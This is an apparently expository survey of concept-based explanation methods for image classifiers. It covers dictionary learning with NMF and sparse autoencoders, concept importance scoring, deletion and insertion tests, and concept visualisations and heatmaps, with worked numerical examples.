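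Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, tested the effect of the number of concepts. They took a ResNet50 trained to recognise bird species, extracted between 5 and 30 concepts with NMF, and passed the activations rebuilt from these concepts to the network's final layer. They counted how often this gave the same answer as the full network. They repeated the test for groups of 4 to 14 species, with ten different groups for each setting. With five concepts, agreement fell sharply, in the worst cases to 20% or less, and the drop was steeper when there were more species. Beyond 15 concepts, agreement stayed roughly constant.

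This experiment does not show that 15 concepts are enough for every class. Each dictionary covered several species, and agreement only requires that the right species still has the highest score. A strategy map divides one class's score among the concepts, and rebuilt activations can get that division wrong even when the top species is unchanged.

With too few concepts, one vector ends up representing several unrelated patterns. The example crops for that concept then look like a jumble, and the analyst may be tempted to name it after the most noticeable pattern.

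A dictionary with too many concepts splits one pattern into several. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes the three or they should count as one.

Such splits can change the colours of a strategy map even though the network stays the same. In the earlier espresso example, foam contributes 2.4 to the logit and coffee 1.6, so the point gets the colour for foam. If a larger dictionary splits foam into "large bubbles" and "fine foam", each contributing 1.2, coffee becomes the most important concept and the point changes colour. Across a whole class, foam would seem much less prevalent. Anyone comparing concept prevalence on two maps should therefore check that both dictionaries have the same size. It also helps to redraw a map with, for instance, 15 and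 35 concepts to see which groups remain.

### Sparse autoencoders and shared dictionaries

In 2023, the sparse autoencoder was a side note. Fel, Boutin and colleagues trained one with ten concepts for a figure and left it out of their table. Since then it has become the main alternative to NMF. In its standard form, the encoder computes the coefficients in a single pass:

u = ReLU(Wa + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the concept vectors in V, weighted by u. Training adjusts W, b and V together to reduce the reconstruction error. To keep most coefficients at zero, some versions add a penalty for large coefficients. Others, called TopK, keep the K largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

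The main practical advantage of an autoencoder is that it learns from small batches and can therefore process hundreds of millions of activations, whereas K-means and NMF in their basic forms process the whole matrix A at once. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared autoencoders with two variants of NMF on four large vision models. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but their dictionaries varied more between training runs.

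This scale allows a single dictionary to serve every class. CRAFT learns 25 concepts for "espresso" and another 25 for "lemon", and nothing connects the two lists. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts on activations from all of ImageNet, allowing 8, 16 or 32 concepts to be active at each position in an image. CRAFT's dictionaries for 1,000 classes would contain more vectors, 25,000 in total, but FaCT's classes share their concepts, so a wheel concept can count towards several kinds of vehicle.

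A concept dictionary shared across classes makes some errors easier to explain. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball picture that their network classified as volleyball. Concepts they interpreted as balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs raised the scores of both classes, while other concepts raised only one. A CRAFT dictionary for "volleyball" could show which concepts raised the volleyball score, but the analyst would have to match them by eye with those in a separate dictionary for "basketball".

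*FaCT* also treats the residual unusually, by having the network compute its answer from the rebuilt activations, so whatever the dictionary misses cannot influence the result. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The explanation applies to the modified network, though, so someone who wants to understand an existing classifier still has to account for the residual.

*ConceptScope* uses a shared dictionary to look for biases in data sets. It trains one autoencoder on patch representations of ImageNet images from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. It then averages each concept's coefficient over an image's patches to describe the whole image. A strategy map could also use a shared dictionary. The analyst would select the images predicted to be espresso, score them on the shared concepts and colour the points as before. But the dictionary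 has to come from the classifier under study, because CLIP's concepts describe what CLIP represents, and a ResNet50 may not represent the same things.

A dictionary this large usually has more concepts than an activation has entries. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* treats this as the typical case for sparse autoencoders and connects it to the older field of sparse coding. With more concepts than entries, many combinations of concepts can rebuild the same activation, and the limit on the number of active concepts has to single out one of them. Results from 2026 show some of the difficulties this creates.

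Using more concepts doesn't always preserve more of the information that matters for classification. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes an autoencoder for CLIP with 49,152 concepts. The researchers classified images from the rebuilt activations, using either all the concepts or only the 50 that were active most often for each class. They had expected more concepts to help, but on several data sets the 50 gave better results than the full dictionary. The comparison may favor the smaller selection, because choosing concepts by class can itself reveal information about the right answer.

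A concept in the dictionary also may not match one thing that people have a word for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this with 15 labels, which were object classes in photographs and star ratings in restaurant and shop reviews. With plain ReLU autoencoders, several concepts together captured 13 of the 15 labels better than any single concept did. For 12 of the 15, a single concept from a TopK autoencoder gave the best result overall. So whether "tench" appears as one concept or as an overlap of several depends partly on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. In a strategy map, a label spread over several concepts causes the same problem as foam split into two concepts.

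The encoder is a further source of error. CRAFT solves a small optimisation problem for every image, while an autoencoder estimates the coefficients in one pass. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the cost of this on synthetic activations, which they had put together from known concept vectors so that they could check the answers. They trained autoencoders, froze the dictionaries and then solved for the coefficients of each activation separately. The table shows the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captured, for TopK autoencoders and for ReLU autoencoders:

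| Concepts in the dictionary | TopK, encoder | TopK, solved separately | ReLU, encoder | ReLU, solved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| about 6,000 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| about 12,000 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

At the smallest size, the dictionaries were nearly correct, and much of the remaining error came from the encoder. At the largest size, the autoencoders had failed to find the true concept vectors, and better coefficients could not make up for that. Choi and colleagues therefore drop the encoder during training as well and solve for the coefficients before every update of the dictionary. This recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. The true concepts in real activations are unknown, so it isn't clear which of these settings those activations resemble.

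The easiest way to improve a strategy map drawn with an existing autoencoder is to keep the autoencoder's dictionary and recompute the coefficients separately for each image. This takes too long for hundreds of millions of patches, but a map usually has only about a thousand images.

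## Scoring how much each concept contributes to the class

A concept can help to rebuild activations and still have no effect on the prediction. The extraction step minimises ‖A − UVᵀ‖², which doesn't include the class weights, so the dictionary covers whatever is prominent in the activations. In the earlier example of St Bernards photographed on grass, suppose the concept vector for grass is (2, 0, 2) and the weights of the class "St Bernard" are (1, 3, −1). A lawn with a coefficient of 5 adds (10, 0, 10) to the activation, which may be most of it, but adds 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 to the logit. Concluding from the extracted grass that the network recognises St Bernards by their lawns would be an example of what Fel, Boutin and colleagues call confirmation bias.

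### Importance as attribution in concept space

Many heatmap methods find important pixels by changing pixels and watching the class score. Fel, Boutin and colleagues noticed that the same methods work on concepts. An analyst changes an image's coefficients u, rebuilds the activation as uVᵀ, passes it through g and watches the score. Here g(uVᵀ) stands for a single number, usually the logit of the class under study. Five of the resulting formulas are:

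| Method | Importance of concept i |
|---|---|
| Gradient (used in TCAV) | ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ |
| Gradient times input | uᵢ · ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(zVᵀ)/∂zᵢ dα, where z = u′ + α(u − u′) |
| Occlusion | g(uVᵀ) − g(u₋ᵢVᵀ), where u₋ᵢ is u with entry i set to 0 |
| Total Sobol index | E[Var(Y when only Mᵢ varies)] / Var(Y), where Y = g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) |

The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the image contained slightly more of the concept. It does not measure how much of the concept the image contains, so a photograph without any foam can have a large gradient for foam. TCAV also discards the size of the gradient and counts only the share of images for which it is positive. A concept that barely raises every image's score therefore gets the same TCAV score as one that raises every score a lot. Kim and colleagues mention that one could take the size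 into account. TCAV is still used in its original form. For example, *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes concept vectors 46 times faster on average than the usual method and uses them in both TCAV and ACE.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the concept's coefficient, so a concept absent from the image scores zero. The method assumes that the gradient would stay the same as the coefficient shrank to zero.

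Integrated gradients avoid that assumption. The analyst picks a baseline u′, usually zero, and averages the gradient along the straight line from u′ to u. Each concept's contribution is its average gradient multiplied by its change from u′ to u. The contributions add up to the difference between the score at u and the score at u′. Fel, Boutin and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points.

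Occlusion removes one concept completely and records how far the score drops.

Total Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output varies with its inputs. The analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept (the mask M), multiplies each concept's coefficient by its number (⊙), records the score and repeats this many times. The index for concept i is the average variance in the score when only that concept's number varies, divided by the total variance. It is called "total" because it includes the concept's interactions with other concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues chose it for CRAFT because it doesn't need gradients, which become noisier the further a layer is from the output.

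Before the penultimate layer, these methods can disagree badly. Suppose the score is u₁ + u₂ but can never exceed 1, as might happen if either of two patterns is enough for the network's answer. For an image with the coefficients (1, 1), each of the two concepts gets the following score:

| Method | Score of each concept |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 |
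| Total Sobol index | 0.6 |

Suppose an image contains two concepts, and either one alone keeps the class score at 1. The gradient for each concept is zero because the score is already at its maximum. Occluding one concept also gives zero because the other keeps the score at 1, even though removing both would lower it to 0. Integrated gradients split the score equally between the concepts. The Sobol indices add up to 1.2 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

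### The exact answer at the penultimate layer

At the penultimate layer, g is a weighted sum, and the contributions follow from simple algebra. Write w for the weights of the class, b for its constant and r for the residual. The activation is the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus the residual:

a = u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ + r

Multiplying by w and adding b gives the logit:

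logit = u₁(v₁ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + r · w + b

Concept i contributes uᵢ(vᵢ · w) to the class score, where uᵢ is the amount of the concept in the image and vᵢ · w is how much one unit of it changes the score.

The earlier example had the concept vectors v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2, 1). Suppose the class has the weights w = (1, 0.5, 2) and no constant. One unit of concept 1 is then worth 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and one unit of concept 2 is worth 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The three images split as follows:

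| Image | Coefficients | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | (0.17, 2.17) | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.83 | 8 |

Images 1 and 3 have the same logit for nearly opposite reasons, and a strategy map would show them in different colours. Image 2 contains equal amounts of the two concepts but gets the colour of concept 1, because a unit of concept 1 adds more to the logit. LENS scores the class as a whole by adding up the columns. Here the logits sum to 23, of which concept 1 contributes 55%, concept 2 contributes 41%, and the residual makes up the other 4%.

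Several of the formulas reduce to this decomposition. The gradient for concept i is vᵢ · w everywhere, so gradient times input gives uᵢ(vᵢ · w). Occlusion removes exactly one term of the sum and gives the same number. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the integrand is constant:

uᵢ · ∫₀¹ (vᵢ · w) dα = uᵢ(vᵢ · w)

The appendix of the paper by Fel, Boutin and colleagues gives half this value because its derivation differentiates the score at αu with respect to u. This brings in an extra factor of α, whose integral from 0 to 1 is one half. The method uses the gradient with respect to the coefficients at each point on the path, which is vᵢ · w everywhere. The contributions for image 1 should add up to its logit of 8, but the printed formula would give 4.

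Halving every contribution leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect the colours of a map or the paper's theorems. It does change how the contributions compare with the residual. With the printed formula, the concepts would account for only 3.58 of the logit for image 3, leaving 4.42 unexplained instead of 0.83.

The plain gradient is a poor score at this layer. It is 4 for concept 1 and 3 for concept 2 in every image, so it can't be used to distinguish image 1 from image 3. TCAV is even worse, because a gradient that is constant across images limits each concept's score to 0 or 1, and here both concepts get 1. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when the analyst adds noise to the coefficients, gives every concept a score of zero.

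Sobol indices are better but lose the sign of each contribution. The random masks all have the same variance, so at this layer a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions. For image 2 this gives 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. Squaring preserves the order of positive contributions, but a concept that lowers the logit by 5 would rank above one that raises it by 4. For their maps, Fel, Boutin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which keep the sign.

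An ordinary network has no such exact decomposition at earlier layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT, a network that does, from B-cos layers. Each layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, with no constant added and with weights that depend on the input. Multiplying these weights through the remaining layers gives the exact contribution of every concept at any layer. In one of their examples, a concept for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". In their tests, these contributions did better than approximate importance measures. But removing a concept can also change the weights, so the logit may not fall by exactly that concept's contribution.

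### Testing the scores by removing concepts

Away from the penultimate layer of an ordinary network, nobody has the true contributions to compare scores with. *CE-FAM* (2025), for example, presents a method for scoring concepts and has to judge its contributions by eye for this reason. Fel, Boutin and colleagues instead adapted three tests from research on heatmaps:

- C-Deletion sets the coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the most important concept, and records the score each time. The result is the area under this curve. Lower is better, because removing important concepts should reduce the score quickly.
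- C-Insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important concept first. Higher is better. (The paper's main text says that concepts return in "increasing order of importance", but the proof in its appendix adds the highest-scoring concept first.)
- C-μFidelity removes random sets of m concepts. It is the correlation between the summed importance of the concepts in each set and the drop in the score when they are removed together. A perfect result is 1.

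For image 2, deleting concept 1 first lowers the score from 7 to 3 and then to 0. The wrong order lowers it from 7 to 4 and then to 0, which leaves a larger area under the curve.

Fel, Picard and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare Sobol indices with TCAV. They drew 100,000 random ImageNet images for each of five seeds and ranked the concepts of a ResNet50V2 by both methods. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. It also did better when they replaced NMF with PCA or with two other factorisation methods. *FACE* (2025) cites this work as its reason for using Sobol indices instead of TCAV.

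The result is unsurprising, since TCAV ignores both the size of the gradient and the amount of the concept. The test also somewhat favours Sobol indices, because they measure the effect of shrinking coefficients towards zero, and a deletion curve measures nearly the same thing. The comparison shows that Sobol indices are better than TCAV, a weak alternative, but it did not include integrated gradients or occlusion.

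According to the 2023 theorems of Fel, Boutin and colleagues, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible result on all three tests in the penultimate layer. RISE scores a concept by the average output over random masks that leave that concept fully in place.

The published proof for deletion and insertion uses the theory of matroids, a branch of combinatorics, but a shorter argument also works. After n concepts are removed, the score is the original score minus their contributions, so it is lowest when those are the n largest contributions. Removing concepts in order of uᵢ(vᵢ · w), largest first, ensures this for every n, so no other order can give a lower deletion curve at any point. By the same reasoning, adding concepts in that order gives the highest possible insertion curve at every point.

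In C-μFidelity, removing a set of concepts lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions. The correlation is therefore 1 for any importance score that equals the contribution times a positive number, plus a constant shared by all concepts. RISE has this form, with a factor of one half. The constant does not affect the correlation because every removed set contains the same number of concepts.

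These results hold for each image separately. A single removal order for the whole class may be wrong for many images. Concept 1 contributes more than concept 2 on average (4.22 against 3.17), so it comes first in the class-wide order. For image 3, however, removing concept 1 lowers the score by only 0.67, while removing concept 2 would lower it by 6.5.

A more serious limit is that the theorems concern the score of the rebuilt activation, and their proofs don't include the residual. If the dictionary contained only v₁, the best coefficient for image 3 would be 0.6, which would contribute 2.4 to the logit of 8 and leave 5.6 in the residual. Integrated gradients would still count as optimal, although they would explain less than a third of the logit.

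An analyst can't tell the residual's share of the logit from its length either. A residual as long as those in the 2023 comparison would contribute nothing if it were perpendicular to w, but could contribute more than all the concepts together if it pointed in nearly the same direction as w. Analysts should therefore report r · w next to the concept contributions.

Some tests have the opposite problem, because they check the rebuilt activations but not the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, showed this with a ResNet50 that classified everyday objects. They built a perfect explanation from the network's own final weights, then replaced its importance scores with random numbers. The test used for ICE, which compares the output from the rebuilt activation with the original output, still gave a perfect result.

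Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called SURF that predicts the logit of every class by multiplying the strength of each concept by its importance and adding up the products. With random importance scores, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13. The predicted top class was still right 97.5% of the time, so checking only the top class would have missed most of the error.

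### Class logit or lead over a rival

A network chooses the class with the highest logit. A concept that raises one class's logit doesn't necessarily lead the network to choose that class, because it may raise another class's logit even more. The grass in the St Bernard photograph could also help the network choose St Bernard without raising that logit, if it lowered the logit of another animal.

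Suppose a rival class in the running example has weights (0, 1.9, 0). For image 3, the rival's logit is 7.6, so the original class leads by 0.4. To divide this lead among the concepts, the analyst replaces w with w minus the rival's weights, which is (1, −1.4, 2). One unit of concept 1 still contributes 4, but one unit of concept 2 now contributes −2.8 + 2 = −0.8.

| Image 3 | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Residual | Total |
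|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logit | 0.67 | 6.50 | 0.83 | 8.0 |
| Rival's logit | 0 | 8.23 | −0.63 | 7.6 |
| Lead over the rival | 0.67 | −1.73 | 1.47 | 0.4 |

In image 3, concept 2 contributes most to the class logit, so a strategy map would colour the image by that concept. But concept 2 adds even more to the rival class's logit, which reduces the class's lead by 1.73. The class stays ahead only because of the residual, so rebuilding the activation from the two concepts alone would change the classifier's decision.

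Leads are also useful because the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding (0, −2, 0) to the weights of both classes would leave the probabilities unchanged, but concept 2's contribution to the class logit of image 3 would change from 6.5 to −2.17. Its contribution to the lead would still be −1.73. A contribution to a single logit therefore depends partly on a choice of weights that does not affect the network's behaviour. Standard training tends to keep the average of all the class weights close to zero, which makes a logit roughly a lead over the average class. Contributions to the logit can then help explain what makes a picture look like an espresso, but not why the network ranked "espresso" above "cup".

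Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, turned this idea into a method. They extracted ten concepts per class with NMF at the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 and applied integrated gradients to the lead instead of the logit. In one example, they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One concept from the beagle dictionary strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important to the beagle logit but did little to separate the two breeds.

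Visser and colleagues also split each contribution to the lead into its effects on the two logits. Several concepts that were important to "beagle" also raised the foxhound logit, which partly cancelled their effect on the lead. These concepts seem to represent features the two hounds share. More of the beagle concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. This may help explain why the network distinguishes beagles from ridgebacks more reliably than from foxhounds.

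To test the method, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the lead over the rival further in the expected direction than removing two random concepts did. The method also outperformed the ordinary class ranking, most clearly at finding concepts that favoured the rival. They advise against relying on the exact sizes of the scores, because NMF loses part of the activation, but found the order and signs informative.

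A lead is especially useful for understanding a mistake. If the network classifies an orange as a lemon, the contributions to the lemon logit show which concepts made it look like a lemon, while the contributions to the lead over "orange" show which concepts made "lemon" score higher than "orange". The sign of a contribution matters too. *CE-FAM* analyses a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that a ResNet50 classified as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow", typical of goldfinches, made a large negative contribution to the logit for "indigo bunting". A method that reported only the sizes of contributions would have listed yellow among the most important concepts without showing that it lowered the logit for the correct class.

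### Zero as the baseline

All the contributions so far compare an image with an activation in which every concept is absent. No photograph is likely to produce such an activation. An analyst could instead compare each image with the average image of the class, in which case concept i contributes (uᵢ − ūᵢ)(vᵢ · w), where ūᵢ is its average coefficient. In the running example, both averages are 1.06:

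| Image | Compared with zero | Compared with the class average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 0) | (3.78, −3.17) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (−0.22, −0.17) |
| 3 | (0.67, 6.5) | (−3.56, 3.33) |

Image 2 is close to the average, so both of its contributions almost disappear, and concept 2 now ranks narrowly above concept 1. The choice between zero and the average matters most for patterns that every image of a class shares, such as the head in the earlier example of dog pictures. Comparing with zero can give such a pattern a large contribution, while comparing with the average gives it almost none. Zero is better for finding out what the network uses to recognise the class, and the average is better for finding out why one image scores higher than another.

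Deletion tests also create activations unlike any that the network normally produces. Removing concept 2 from image 3 leaves (0.33, 0, 0.17), which is much shorter than the activation of any image in the example. This doesn't affect the arithmetic at the penultimate layer, because the weighted sum is calculated the same way for every activation. At earlier layers, the rest of the network may respond erratically, and the score may drop because the activation is strange rather than because the concept was important. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable for this reason. They also cite research on heatmaps in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its use of undesirable features.

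*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several heatmap tests designed to avoid this problem. ROAR retrains the model after removing the supposedly important content, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD instead fills the gaps with plausible content, and it also addresses the risk that the shape of the removed region reveals the class. Retraining has a drawback for strategy maps, since the retrained network is no longer the one the map describes.

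Setting concepts to zero is still common. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this method to compare concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to make predictions from a set of concepts. On bird photographs, the standard model had an area of 0.097 under its deletion curve and 0.742 under its insertion curve. A variant called CEM had a similar insertion area, 0.708, but a much higher deletion area, 0.465. This may be because CEM spreads its information over more concepts, or because setting a concept to zero doesn't remove it properly. The curves alone don't show which explanation is correct.

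Even when zero does remove a concept, there is more than one way to remove it, and Visser and colleagues compare two. The first sets the concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activation, which loses the residual. The second subtracts from the original activation the part that points along the concept vector. This keeps most of the residual but also removes some of any concept that points in a similar direction.

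For image 2, setting the coefficient of concept 1 to zero leaves (0, 2, 1), which is concept 2, and lowers the logit by 4. Subtracting the full component along v₁ leaves (−0.4, 2, 0.8) and lowers the logit by 4.8. The extra 0.8 comes from concept 2, which overlaps with concept 1 in the last entry. The subtraction also leaves a negative entry, −0.4, which a ResNet50 could not produce.

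## Showing what a concept is and where it lies in an image

A concept vector is a list of 2,048 numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether it represents foam or porcelain. Analysts therefore visualize it by collecting the image crops with the highest coefficients for the concept, generating a synthetic image that activates it, or drawing a heatmap of it over a photograph. Someone then names the concept from these pictures.

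Fel, Picard and colleagues examined a photograph of an astronaut that a ResNet50 had classified as a shovel. They used example crops to name the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", and heatmaps to show where each appeared in the photograph. They concluded that the network had treated the trousers of the spacesuit, which it had probably never seen in training, as ski pants. How far this conclusion holds depends on what the crops and heatmaps can show.

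### The crops with the highest coefficients

The simplest display shows the few crops with the highest coefficients for a concept. These are real images, and people understand them quickly. But if a dictionary comes from 10,000 crops and the display shows ten, the viewer sees only the top 0.1%.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a way to name single neurons automatically, also checks whether the names fit images that activate a neuron less strongly. The names fitted the top 0.1% of images quite well, but random samples from the top 1% and the top 5% often showed various things only loosely related to the name. Names for colours fitted these samples better than names for objects. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because if only 2% of the images contain a certain object, the top 5% must include images without it.

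Most images in a strategy map fall outside this extreme. A photograph gets the colour for "handle" whenever that concept contributes most to its score, even if the coefficient is moderate. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows the danger of looking only at the extreme, using a classifier with a known bias. Images from the middle of an output neuron's activation range revealed the bias, while those that activated it most did not.

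An analyst can reduce this risk with little extra work by adding random crops from lower ranges, such as the top 1%, the top 10% and the middle of the nonzero coefficients. If the crops soon show any pale curved edge instead of handles as the coefficients fall, "handle" is too narrow a name.

Crops also contain more than one thing. A crop of ski pants may include legs, folds, padded fabric and a bright background. People tend to name the object, but the network may respond to any of these.

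### Synthetic images

Feature visualisation searches for an image that excites a concept as much as possible. A computer starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that raises a score. For their concepts, Fel, Picard and colleagues used this score, minus a penalty for unnatural images:

score(x) = (h(x) · v) × cos(h(x), v)

The dot product h(x) · v measures how strongly an image activates a concept, and the cosine measures how purely, reaching 1 when the activation points exactly along the concept vector. In the running example with v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2, 1), an image with the activation (4, 0, 2) contains only concept 1. Its dot product with v₁ is 10 and its cosine is 1, so its score is 10. An image with the activation (4, 4, 4) contains the same amount of concept 1 and an equal amount of concept 2. Its dot product is higher, at 12, but its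 cosine is only 0.77, so its score is 9.3. The search therefore ranks the image that shows concept 1 alone higher.

Without further restrictions, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise that excites the network but means nothing to people. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a remedy called MACO, which supplies the synthetic images on the LENS website. It relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which says how strong it is, and a phase φ, which says where its crests lie:

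x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their averages over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases, so the image always has a natural mixture of coarse and fine detail. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still change what matters most to a viewer.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict a network's responses. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would excite an output unit more. Beforehand, some participants had seen MACO images for that unit, some had seen images from an older method, and some had seen no synthetic images. Those who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images from the older method. The older method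 gave no significant advantage over seeing no synthetic images. Each unit in this test represented a whole class, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as foam.

Making the images more realistic can weaken the network's response to them. In one test on a vision transformer, images from the full method reached an average logit of 5.1. When the researchers left out the random cropping, the added noise and a mask that fades unimportant areas, the logit rose to 11.7 but the images became less realistic. A MACO image is a natural-looking image that excites the concept, and stranger images may excite it far more. If a network relied on a faint high-frequency pattern left by a camera, MACO's fixed magnitudes could hide it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from natural statistics.

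They also cite research in which real example images helped people more than synthetic ones did. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that a single optimised image may not represent everything a unit responds to, and that people choose what to see in it. Even a clear picture of trousers would not show how the concept affects the prediction. LENS puts synthetic images next to real crops, which is sensible because a disagreement between the two would be a sign that it is too early to name the concept.

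### Heatmaps from ICE

ICE can locate a concept with almost no extra work because it already has a coefficient for each position in the 7 by 7 grid. To draw a heatmap, Zhang and colleagues enlarge this grid to the size of the photograph. For their example pictures, they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and highlight the areas above 0.5.

This map also has a simple relation to the class score. Because the penultimate activation is the average over the grid, a position p with coefficient sₚ for concept i contributes

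sₚ(vᵢ · w) / 49

to the logit. In the running example one unit of concept 1 is worth 4, so a position with a coefficient of 4.9 contributes 0.4. The factor vᵢ · w is the same everywhere in the image, so a map of the concept's presence and a map of its contribution have the same shape.

Rescaling each photograph's map separately can mislead, however, because the highest value becomes 1 and some area is always highlighted, even if the concept is barely present. The coefficient for the whole image should therefore accompany the map.

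The grid is also coarse: each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) criticize enlarged grids for producing ambiguous, block-like regions that may cut across objects. Their method, HU-MCD, starts from segments that follow object boundaries. The resulting map is easier to read, but its sharp outline comes from the segmentation network, so it doesn't show that the classifier separated the object as neatly.

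### Heatmaps from CRAFT

CRAFT averages over positions before it factorises, so its coefficients describe a whole image or crop. Fel, Picard and colleagues recover the location by asking how much a concept's coefficient would change if a pixel changed. By the chain rule, this is the product of two rates:

∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a · ∂a/∂x

Standard software calculates ∂a/∂x, the effect of the pixels on the activation, by working backwards through h. Calculating ∂u/∂a, the effect of the activation on the coefficients, is harder because the non-negative least-squares fit that produces the coefficients gives no simple formula for them.

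The solution of that fit does satisfy known conditions. For each concept i, let dᵢ = (uVᵀ − a) · vᵢ, the rate at which half the squared error would change if uᵢ increased. At the best u, every concept has

uᵢ ≥ 0, dᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢdᵢ = 0

Either a concept is present and a small change to its coefficient would not reduce the error to first order, or its coefficient is zero and raising it would not reduce the error. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a solution to a constrained optimization problem.

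The equations among them can be written together as F(u, d, a) = 0. When a changes slightly, u and d have to change so that F stays at zero. Writing z for u and d together, this requires (∂F/∂z)dz + (∂F/∂a)da = 0, which gives

∂z/∂a = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂a

This is the implicit function theorem, and the part of ∂z/∂a that belongs to u is the missing rate. The analyst can compute it from the conditions at the end point, without tracing the steps by which the computer found u.

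For a fixed dictionary, the result is easy to interpret. Concepts that are present respond as in ordinary least squares among themselves, and concepts that are clearly absent do not respond at all. Image 2 in the running example has the activation (2, 2, 2) and the coefficients (1, 1). With the class weights w = (1, 0.5, 2), raising one entry of its activation by 1 has these effects:

| Entry raised by 1 | Coefficient of concept 1 | Coefficient of concept 2 | Class logit |
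|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.42 | −0.08 | +1 |
| Second | −0.08 | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| Third | +0.17 | +0.17 | +2 |

The earlier image with the activation (4, 0, 0) has the coefficients (1.6, 0), so concept 2 is absent and its map is blank. If negative coefficients were allowed, the same calculation would give concept 2 the rates in the table and produce a heatmap for something that is not in the picture.

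In principle, any gradient-based heatmap method can now explain a concept's coefficient instead of a class score. In a figure on chain saws, Fel, Picard and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's grid of activations by their average gradients. If Grad-CAM is applied to the last grid before the classifier averages over positions, its map is close to ICE's and has the same coarse grid. Each position gets, up to a constant factor, the coefficient that ordinary least squares would assign to it using only the concepts present in the whole image, with negative values set to zero.

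An analyst can also locate a concept without gradients by covering different parts of the photograph, recomputing the activation and refitting the coefficients each time. If the "ski pants" coefficient falls most when the spacesuit's trousers are covered, the map highlights the trousers. This method is simple, but the coefficient may fall partly because the covered photographs look unlike anything the network was trained on.

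### What a concept heatmap shows

A concept attribution map marks the pixels that raise the concept's coefficient, which may differ from those that raise the class score. In the table above, the third entry matters most to the logit, but concept 1 responds most to the first entry. A heatmap for concept 1 would therefore emphasise different pixels from a heatmap for the class.

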